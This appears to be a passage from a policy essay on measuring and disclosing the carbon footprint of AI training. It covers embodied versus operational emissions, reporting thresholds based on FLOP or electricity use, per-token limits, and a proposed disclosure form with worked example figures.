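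Suppose an operator has old and new servers standing idle and must choose where to run a job. The job would use 100 kWh on the old servers, with no share of embodied carbon because those servers have passed their assumed life. It would use 70 kWh on the new servers, with a 15 kg share of embodied carbon. At 0.3 kg per kWh, the totals are 30 kg for the old servers and 36 kg for the new ones. An operator who chose the lower total would use the old servers and emit 9 kg more from electricity, while the emissions from making the new servers have already happened and would be the same either way.

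*The Sunk Carbon Fallacy* (Bashir et al., 2024) argues that schedulers should ignore the embodied carbon of existing servers because it has already been emitted. The argument holds for scheduling but not for buying equipment. A company that runs more experiments eventually orders more servers, and it can still avoid their embodied carbon until it places the order. The paper also includes embodied carbon when reporting the carbon emitted to produce a model. If a report lists embodied and operational carbon separately, a scheduler can use only the operational figure.

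Embodied carbon should have its own line in a report, even though AI chips draw so much power that electricity usually causes most of the emissions on an average grid. Operators also replace these chips early, which strengthens the case for counting hardware because halving a chip's life doubles its embodied carbon per hour. Bashir and colleagues cite estimates that embodied carbon makes up between 14.5% and 30% of life-cycle emissions. Even Olmo 3's 4% is above the roughly 1% that life-cycle standards typically let assessors ignore.

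A small embodied share can also result from a narrow boundary. *Quantifying and Disclosing the Environmental Footprint of AI in Research* (2026) estimates the emissions of a training run on 512 A100 chips for 24 days. Electricity accounts for 25.8 tonnes and hardware for 1.0 tonne, or 4% of the total, at 90 kg per GPU spread over three years. Adding 350 kg per GPU for the host server, as the Lucie study does, would raise the hardware emissions to about 5 tonnes, or 16% of the total.

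The paper also describes a small job in Montréal, on a very clean grid, and concludes that hardware dominates the footprint when power is renewable. By its own figures, hardware accounts for only 0.02 kg of the 0.07 kg total, or 29%. Readers can spot such a mismatch when embodied and operational carbon are reported on separate lines.

Separate lines matter even more under ETSI's guidelines, which count the electricity for initial training in the "production" stage, along with making the hardware. A single production figure would mix the two. ETSI also prefers market-based emission factors, while Tier 1 of Amazon's proposal uses location-based ones. A rule should require both, because they can give very different totals for the same electricity.

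### Which projects have to report

Denmark's first carbon limit covered only buildings above 1,000 square metres, and the European disclosure rule will start at the same size. AI law already has a size threshold in FLOP, which a carbon rule could use to decide who reports.

The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would be a poor choice for a reporting rule, because the final runs of Olmo 3, Moshi, BLOOM and Lucie all fell below it. Olmo 3's 1.49 million GPU-hours would come to 5.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP even if they had all run at 10¹⁵ operations per second, about the H100's peak. At the same speed, Moshi's final runs would come to less than 5 × 10²³ FLOP, though the whole project used 5,000 MWh.

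A threshold based on electricity use would fit the purpose better. A threshold of 1,000 MWh for the whole project would cover Olmo 3, Moshi and probably BLOOM, but not the attempt to reproduce a music-separation model, which used 24 MWh. However, a project's boundaries are less clear than a building's, so developers could stay below the threshold by splitting their experiments among several projects. If each company also had to report its total research electricity for the year, officials could look for work missing from its project accounts.

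A carbon rule should not change the FLOP thresholds for dangerous models, because adjusting them for carbon would make them a worse guide to risk. If a regulator multiplied each run's FLOP by the carbon intensity of its electricity, a developer in France could use about 15 times as much compute as one in Texas before the safety duties applied. Developers can report compute and carbon on the same form, as long as no formula combines them.

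### A limit per unit of service

An official can check a building's floor area before construction starts, but a model's lifetime output is unknown when its developer releases it, so nobody could check in advance whether the model would meet a carbon limit per token.

There is also no agreement on what to count. Comparisons under the ISO standards need a unit that represents the same function at the same quality. For text, ETSI suggests counting the tokens in the prompt, in the answer and in the model's "thinking". It leaves quality out of this example because quality is hard to define, and good text could mean text that is easy to read, grammatically correct or free of false statements. For images, it suggests counting bytes, reasoning that file size reflects quality. But the same picture can take up more bytes if the software compresses it badly.

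Bashir and colleagues found a weakness in every unit they compared. Counting per token is misleading because a 50-token reasoning step can take more resources than a simple 500-token answer. Dividing by revenue would make a model look cleaner whenever it became more profitable.

They estimate that the choice of boundary can change a figure about fivefold, the choice of unit 6- to 25-fold and the assumed lifetime twofold. They conclude that two honest reports on the same model could differ more than 100-fold. Multiplying the three factors gives a range of 60 to 250, so their conclusion holds only towards the upper end, but even a 60-fold difference would make a legal limit meaningless.

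The calculator in *Quantifying and Disclosing the Environmental Footprint of AI in Research* grades workloads from A to E. For training, it divides emissions by FLOP and compares the result with a reference set of published workloads, giving an A to the best 15% and an E to the worst 15%. A developer who ran twice as many failed experiments on the same machines would get the same grade, because emissions and FLOP would rise in proportion. Grades also depend on the national grid, so the paper advises against using them to penalise researchers.

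Limits could start with the data centres and servers used for training, because their embodied carbon can be measured against stable units. A regulator could limit a data centre's embodied carbon per megawatt of computing capacity, or a server's per unit of peak speed. Both figures are available before the equipment is used, as a building's embodied carbon is before it is occupied.

### A minimal disclosure form

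The form below combines the fields that these proposals share. The example entries are for the hypothetical run on 2,000 chips for 40 days. The whole-project entries assume the same ratio of development to final-run GPU-hours as Olmo 3, excluding data generation, and the same emissions for every GPU-hour.

| Field | Final run | Whole project | Can developers fill it in today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, if any, and who reported its training | None | None | Yes |
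| Chip type and GPU-hours | 1.92 million | 10.8 million | Yes, from job logs |
| Site electricity, PUE, and whether measured | 2,600 MWh | 14,600 MWh | Yes, though tenants need data from the cloud company |
| Grid region, dates and emission factor | Texas, 332 g per kWh | The same | Yes |
| Operational carbon, location-based | 865 tonnes | 4,850 tonnes | Yes |
| Operational carbon, market-based | Depends on contracts | Depends on contracts | Yes |
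| Embodied carbon of chips and servers, with source and assumed life | 28 tonnes | 160 tonnes | With public estimates |
| Embodied carbon of the data centre, with source | 27 tonnes | 150 tonnes | With rough estimates |
| Location-based total | 920 tonnes | 5,160 tonnes | Yes, with the estimates above |
| What the account leaves out, and its likely size | Storage, disposal | Storage, disposal | Yes |
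| Expected lifetime use, with its unit | Forecast | Forecast | Only for models the developer serves itself |
| Independent verifier | Name | Name | Yes, but without a common rule to check against |

The developer or its cloud company already has the records needed for most of these fields. Bashir and colleagues point out that Amazon, Google and Microsoft give cloud customers emissions data through online dashboards, but that no current standard requires developers to report both energy and carbon. With both figures, a reader can tell whether a low carbon total comes from efficient computing or from a clean grid.

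The two embodied lines are the least reliable, but the totals would be more misleading without them, especially on clean grids. A regulator could accept public estimates for these lines at first, then require EPDs once the category rule for equipment is final and enough suppliers have published them. Water use would be a useful optional field, because some ways of cutting a data centre's carbon emissions make it use more water.
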